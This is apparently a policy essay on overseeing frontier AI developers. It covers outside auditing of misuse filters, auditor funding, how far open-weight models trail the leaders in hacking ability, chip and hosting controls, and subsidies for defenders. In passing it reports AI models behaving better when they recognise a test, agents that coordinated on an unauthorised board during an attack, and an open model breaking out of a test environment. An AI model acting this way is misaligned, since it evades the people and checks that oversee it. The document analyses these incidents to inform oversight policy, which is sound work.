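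An outside evaluator checking a misuse filter can read its design and send it dangerous requests, including some the developer hasn't seen. But a good result shows only that the filter works when tested. The evaluator also needs to know whether the filter runs on all the traffic it should cover, and what the staff do when it raises an alarm. Learning this requires the developer's logs and conversations with the people on duty.

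An evaluator can check the logs quickly if they can choose which requests to examine. Suppose the filter has been skipping 1 per cent of requests, perhaps because an engineer exempted some customers who complained about delays. An evaluator who examines 300 requests at random has about a 95 per cent chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of finding at least one that was skipped. That chance may fall to zero if the developer picks the requests.

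Casper, Ezell and colleagues argue in *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that an auditor who can only send requests and read the answers will miss problems that someone with access to the model's internal workings could find. They also want auditors to see documents, training methods and the results of the developer's own tests. For example, METR reported in August 2026 that the agents in the Hugging Face attack had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that nobody had authorised. No outsider could have discovered that by sending requests to a finished product.

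Embedded evaluators are the most promising way so far to check that developers keep their agreements, because someone who works inside a company may notice things it has not thought to report. But developers worry about leaks. An evaluator who worked for all five could reveal one company's release plans to another, perhaps unintentionally, which would be an antitrust problem as well as a commercial one. Separate teams and strict confidentiality would reduce that risk.

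The accord's auditors have a narrower task than an embedded evaluator might have. They are to assess whether a company's controls operate as the company intended. If a developer designed its filter to stop half of all dangerous requests, and it did, an auditor could truthfully report that the filter operated as intended. At their regular meetings, the companies could solve this by agreeing on minimum results for each control, and that kind of standard-setting is among the safer forms of cooperation under antitrust law.

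### Who pays the auditor

Under the White House deadlines, each developer hires its own auditor. Auditors therefore know that a developer can replace them if it finds them too strict.

The best evidence on the problem comes from pollution control. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories chose and paid the private auditors who measured their emissions. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan tested an alternative in a two-year field experiment (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). They randomly assigned auditors to a randomly chosen group of factories, paid those auditors from a central pool and had someone else repeat some of the measurements. Under the ordinary system, auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when true emissions were usually higher. Auditors in the new system reported much more honestly, and the factories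 they audited cut their pollution.

AI developers could copy the Gujarat audit scheme without a new law. The five developers could pay into a common fund, which would assign evaluators by lottery and send a second team to repeat some of the tests. In Gujarat, there were several hundred factories, so an auditor who lost one client could find others. With only five developers, an evaluator who upsets one may lose a fifth of the market, which gives evaluators hired by the developers even more reason to be lenient.

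Existing arrangements are vulnerable to this criticism. The American Conservative reports that Anthropic has hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. The article is an attack on Amodei's proposals, and the figure needs confirmation from a better source. If it is right, Accenture receives $200 million a year from the company it checks. That is under half a per cent of Accenture's revenue, so it could afford to lose the contract, while a small specialist might not. The same article says that METR claims to take no money from AI companies, but objects that Open Philanthropy has helped to fund it. Open Philanthropy's co-founder, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. These ties show how small the field is, not that METR's findings are wrong, and they would matter less if evaluators had public funding.

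### Adoption on paper

A company can adopt a safety measure in its documents and hardly use it. From 2009 to 2015, for example, Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised the standard emissions test and turned the pollution controls fully on only during the test. The cars passed on the dynamometer, the machine that Steinhardt praises for giving repeatable results, but on the road some emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the difference by driving the cars with portable measuring equipment on board.

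An AI developer could produce a similar result without cheating, because AI models sometimes recognise that they are being tested and behave better than usual, even if nobody trained them to. An evaluator should therefore compare a model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in real use, as the researchers in West Virginia did with the cars.

More often, adoption on paper means taking a real measure but leaving something out. OpenAI's Superalignment team reportedly lacked most of its promised computing power, and the outside test finished after the company's employees were already using the model. In both cases, the company could truthfully say that it had done something, and only the amount of computing power or the date of the test showed how little that meant. A developer could meet the accord's December deadline in the same way, by signing a contract that lets the auditor read documents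 but not logs.

Developers that claim to use outside evaluation can be asked whether an evaluation has ever changed a release. Suppose each test has a one-in-five chance of finding a problem serious enough to require a fix. The chance that 20 tests in a row would find no such problem is about 1 per cent. If a developer reports 20 tests and no changes, either its models are unusually safe or the tests are too weak, too late or too easy to ignore. To show which is true, an agreement could require each company to publish when evaluators got access, what they could not examine, and what the company changed in response to the evaluation.

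## Developers outside the small group

A law or agreement that covers five developers prevents misuse only until someone else offers an equally dangerous model. That could be an open-weight model, which people can run without the developer's filters. If open-weight models trail the leaders by a few months, the five companies control each dangerous capability only for those months.

### How far open models trail the leaders

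In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated how far open-weight models lag behind the leading model in general ability, using an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open-weight model available and looked for the last date on which the leading model was not clearly better. The average lag was four months, or six if the open model had to score strictly higher than the closed one (a model whose parameters the developer keeps private). The average from January 2023 to October 2025 was three months, so open models have not been gaining ground on this measure.

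The true lag may be longer. Epoch AI points out that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers tune them harder for the public ones, and that leading companies don't always release their best models. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If that applied to Epoch AI's four-month figure, the lag would be nearly eight months.

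In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which covers only hacking. AISI staff gave models 70 short cybersecurity tasks and several simulated networks to attack. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, matched closed models released four months earlier. On a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. In 2025, AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months.

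AISI warns that its simulated networks have no active defenders and that its results don't cover other capabilities. The results also don't show whether open models can repeat the jump in hacking ability that two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, came out in August and may have repeated part of it. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports a test of whether models can turn flaws in Chrome's code into working attacks. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. This is only one benchmark, and Anthropic, which ran the comparison, competes with Z.ai. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) puts GLM-5.3 further behind on Epoch AI's index of cyber ability. A lag of four to seven months is therefore a reasonable estimate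 for hacking.

### A rule that takes a year to bind

If the leading developers reached a dangerous new capability on 1 January, open models would have it between May and August. If a government responded with a rule that took 12 months to take effect, the rule would apply from the following January, five to eight months after open models had gained the capability.

Twelve months is a realistic estimate of the time between a law's signing and its taking effect. New York's RAISE Act takes effect about a year after the governor signed it, although California's SB 53 took only about three months. Neither interval includes the time legislators spent writing the law.

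| When the rule starts to bind the leaders | If open models catch up in 4 months | If open models catch up in 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| Before the capability appears | 4 months of control | 7 months of control |
| 3 months after it appears | 1 month of control | 4 months of control |
| 12 months after it appears | 8 months too late | 5 months too late |

A law that requires an outside test of every new model comes too late for capabilities that have already spread when it takes effect, but it still covers whatever the leading developers build next. If lawmakers instead write a separate rule for each new danger, every rule will come late.

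Even a rule that is already in force gains only a few months, so its value depends on how people use that time. In April, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations that defend software, and attackers had a comparable model less than five months later. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, written for Anthropic (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), reports that these organisations found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software in the meantime.

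A rule can also shorten the leaders' head start. If it delayed their releases by three months and open developers did not wait, the lag between releases, now four to seven months, would shrink to one to four months. It would shrink less if open developers learn partly by training on answers from the leaders' models, because the delay would then slow them too.

### What Chinese developers have promised

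Many of the strongest open-weight models come from a few Chinese companies, including Z.ai, Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba. The three Chinese companies that promised safety frameworks at the Seoul summit have not published them, but Chinese developers have made other commitments at home. Zhang and colleagues describe a December 2024 pledge by seventeen companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and ByteDance, to assess models before release and keep testing them afterwards. Five more companies signed an updated version in July 2025, which also covers the risk that people will abuse AI "in frontier fields". As Zhang and colleagues describe them, neither version commits a company to stop at a particular level of danger.

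The non-profit Shanghai AI Laboratory and the social enterprise Concordia AI produced the most detailed Chinese framework. It sets "yellow lines", which call for more protection, and "red lines", which can lead a developer to restrict a model's development or release. Both kinds of line cover hacking, biological threats and loss of control. The framework is a template for companies to adopt. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its own models for hacking and self-replication but did not publish the results.

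Chinese law already requires developers to register public-facing models and pass a security assessment before release. Zhang and colleagues note that the assessments mainly concern content and security, not catastrophes, though regulators could extend them.

Some Chinese AI companies changed how they released models in the second half of 2026. Z.ai delayed publishing GLM-5.3's parameters for two weeks while selected security partners used the model in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). In October, China's commerce ministry proposed banning the export of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure or government networks. Ding and Anderson's *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* reports that Tencent and Moonshot then released models with reduced hacking ability, and that Alibaba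 withheld the parameters of its newest flagship model.

Moonshot removed cybersecurity data from the training of its Kimi K3.1 Pro. This may last longer than training a model to refuse, because a user would have to teach the model the missing material. AISI says users can often reverse refusal training easily. But the effect of removing the data was modest. Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* reports that the released model solved 81 per cent of the problems in Moonshot's own hard hacking test, compared with 90.5 per cent for the unrestricted version. A DeepSeek model scored 85.7 per cent on the same test, according to ITHome's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, so someone who wanted more hacking ability than Moonshot allowed could get it from a competitor.

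Open-weight developers are also few enough to negotiate with, and most of the leading ones answer to one government. But nobody can recall a model once people have copied it, so a single release is enough to spread a dangerous capability. If six such developers each had an independent 80 per cent chance of withholding that capability (an invented figure), the chance that all six would withhold it would be 26 per cent.

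### Customers and investors who move

A rule that binds only some developers may send customers and investors to the others. Climate economists study a similar problem, carbon leakage, in which a carbon price in one country moves production, and its emissions, to another. Naegele and Zaklan, in *Does the EU ETS Cause Carbon Leakage in European Manufacturing?* (2019), found no evidence that the EU's carbon market had done this. Their data came from its early years, when permits were cheap and industries exposed to foreign competition received many of them free. Aichele and Felbermayr, in *Kyoto and Carbon Leakage* (2015), did find leakage. Countries with binding targets under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, imported about 8 per cent more carbon from countries without such targets, counting the carbon emitted to make the goods.

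AI customers can switch much faster than steelworks. A business that buys AI through an API may be able to change supplier in days. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judge that the open models GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and other tasks behind most of Anthropic's growth. Open models can also be cheaper to run. AISI paid roughly $85 to run one of its simulated attacks with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and estimates that the attack would cost $46 with GLM-5.2.

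If customers have stayed with the leaders despite that price difference, a filter that adds 1 per cent to computing costs is unlikely to drive many away. A rule that delays releases for months or blocks much legitimate work could drive away many more. Investment would probably move more slowly than customers, because a developer needs chips as well as money to train a model.

The number of customers who leave a developer is a poor guide to the harm. If 10 per cent of production moves to escape a carbon price, roughly 10 per cent of the benefit is lost. But if 1,000 of a developer's million customers left to escape a misuse filter, the developer's revenue would hardly change, and those 1,000 might include nearly everyone the filter was meant to stop.

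The EU has started to charge importers for the carbon emitted in making goods such as steel and cement, so that foreign producers gain less from avoiding its carbon price. An AI equivalent would apply the same safety rules to any company that sells access to a model in the country, including companies that host someone else's open-weight model. This would protect leading developers from losing ordinary business to hosts with weaker safeguards, but it wouldn't reach a criminal who runs a downloaded copy. American policy has not gone that far. The White House's voluntary reviews of frontier models for cyber risk didn't cover open models as of August, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

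### Does the danger come from the users or the developers?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor would direct policy away from the leading companies. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI affects society when people and organisations adopt it, which takes much longer than inventing it. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors, because owners had to redesign buildings and reorganise work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly too, especially where mistakes are dangerous, which would give institutions time to adapt.

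They also doubt that a developer can prevent misuse from inside the model. A model asked to write a persuasive email can't tell whether the sender is a salesperson or a fraudster, so the better defence is the recipient's email filter. They oppose limiting powerful AI to a few approved developers, because such limits would be hard to enforce and would make everyone depend on a few companies. They recommend building resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, whoever causes it.

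But attackers can use new models without reorganising a factory. In one test Kumari describes, a smaller version of GLM-5.3 combined two known flaws into an attack on Chrome with 20 minutes of human attention, eight hours of computing and $20.40. The Next Web quotes a critic, Papadatos, who points out that a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week but a hospital cannot. Slow adoption may protect workers from sudden upheaval while leaving hospitals exposed. Defenders can use the same tools, though. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself against OpenAI's agents.

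Other researchers think the greatest danger is inside the leading companies. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), warn that a company may use its most capable systems internally to speed up its own research, long before the public sees them. The attack on Hugging Face fits this concern, because the agents were being tested and no customer had adopted them. If the worst outcome is a developer losing control of its newest system, slow adoption by users offers no protection, and developers six months behind matter less. Those developers still matter, because Ding and Anderson report that Kimi K3, an open-weight model, broke out of an AISI test environment.

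The disagreement is partly about which harm to worry about most. Resilience is the better defense against hacking done with models that anyone can download, because regulating the leading developers can't undo the release of those models. If only one company has a dangerous system, only people who work there or supervise it can act in time.

### Controlling chips and cloud computing

Even if the number of developers grows, they will depend on a few chip makers and cloud companies. Belfield proposes that companies' access to advanced chips depend on oversight, and that countries without certified rules lose the right to import them. A registry would give each chip a unique identity, and auditors would check random samples of chips. Auditors could also send coded challenges to chips in a data centre, because a chip that did not answer in time might be busy with an undeclared training run.

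These controls work best against the largest training runs, but developers behind the leaders don't need runs that large. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, with about 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations, a seventeenth of the 10²⁶ threshold in American state laws. The model scored 148 on Epoch AI's index, close to the 150 scored by OpenAI's GPT-5, which came out less than six months earlier and took perhaps eleven times as much computing to train. A chip rule for runs above 10²⁶ operations would not have covered Kimi K2.5, and a threshold low enough to cover it would also cover many developers who pose little danger.

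Suppliers also influence who runs a finished model. ITHome calculates that Kimi K3.1 Pro's parameters take up about 5.6 terabytes, or 1.4 terabytes when compressed, far too much for a home computer. Most people will therefore use it through a hosting company, which can watch for attacks and close accounts. Moonshot's licence already requires large hosting businesses to sign a separate agreement, and Moonshot could use that agreement to require monitoring.

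Hosts do little to prevent misuse so far. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (2026), Ament, Edelman and Barry report using GLM-5.3 to build attacks on the Firefox browser without triggering safeguards at any provider. They had described the work as a security exercise, but a criminal could describe it the same way.

Smaller models weaken this control. GLM-5.3 Flash, the version that produced the $20.40 attack, has 320 billion parameters, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Compressed in the same way as Kimi K3.1 Pro, it would be about 160 gigabytes, which a well-equipped workstation can hold. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists its August 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer hardware matched the frontier within a year or less. Hosting companies can therefore delay misuse, perhaps by several months, but people can eventually run models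 with the same capabilities on equipment that no supplier monitors.

### Protection that many people have to buy

When a dangerous capability has spread, people can still make its targets harder to attack. In software, this means finding flaws, writing fixes and installing them on every affected computer. Frontier models have made finding flaws much faster, but attackers can also learn from a published fix where the flaw was.

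Ament and colleagues tested how quickly an attacker could exploit the gap between publishing a security fix and delivering it to users. They gave GLM-5.3 the fixes that Mozilla had published for Firefox but not yet delivered. The model built a web page that could read files from a visitor's computer, and it succeeded against all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest attempt took 12 hours. Similar attempts on Chrome failed after about $100,000 of computing, though a better model might succeed. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview could turn 21 Windows fixes into eight complete attacks without seeing the source code.

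The makers of Firefox and Chrome now send out updates every week. They set that schedule for hundreds of millions of people, so a government that wants faster updates can talk to the two of them. It can't do that with hospitals, schools and small businesses, which each decide whether to replace old equipment, pay for monitoring or install updates promptly. Many are marginal adopters, like households considering solar panels.

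Suppose a security service costs a clinic $3,000 a year, and 10,000 clinics value it at amounts spread evenly between $0 and $4,000 (these figures are invented). A $1,000 subsidy would raise the number of clinics buying it from 2,500 to 5,000. The subsidy would cost $5 million, or $2,000 for each extra clinic. Half the money would go to clinics that would have bought the service anyway, about the same proportion as in California's solar programme.

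The benefit also grows with each clinic that adopts protection, much as it does with each solar panel installed. A clinic that protects itself is safer even if its neighbours do nothing, so protecting half of the clinics is worthwhile. Some attackers would turn to the unprotected clinics, which reduces the benefit, but criminals who have to search longer for each victim will usually attack fewer.

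Other clean energy policies also carry over. Governments run many hospitals and schools, so they could buy security services in bulk for them. A public rating could make protection visible, which matters because people copied solar panels they could see on their neighbours' homes. A guaranteed order could pay for a tool that fixes security flaws in old medical devices, since independent testers could plant flaws in a device and check that the tool fixed them without breaking anything. The seller and the user would be different organisations, as they are for vaccines. A start-up that built such a tool would have thousands of possible customers instead of five.

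Leading developers have begun to create this market. A blogger at jyn.dev notes that Anthropic's and OpenAI's programmes for defenders were funded at first and later sold as products. Large companies can pay for them, but a rural hospital may not be able to, so it is a better target for a subsidy than a bank that would buy protection anyway.

A government has to start paying for protection before the danger arrives. If a hospital takes a year to approve a purchase, a subsidy announced when the leading developers reach a new hacking capability won't protect it until five to eight months after open models have caught up. Some old devices can't be updated, and replacing them takes even longer. Protection against an engineered pathogen could include vaccines and better ventilation, which would take years to prepare.
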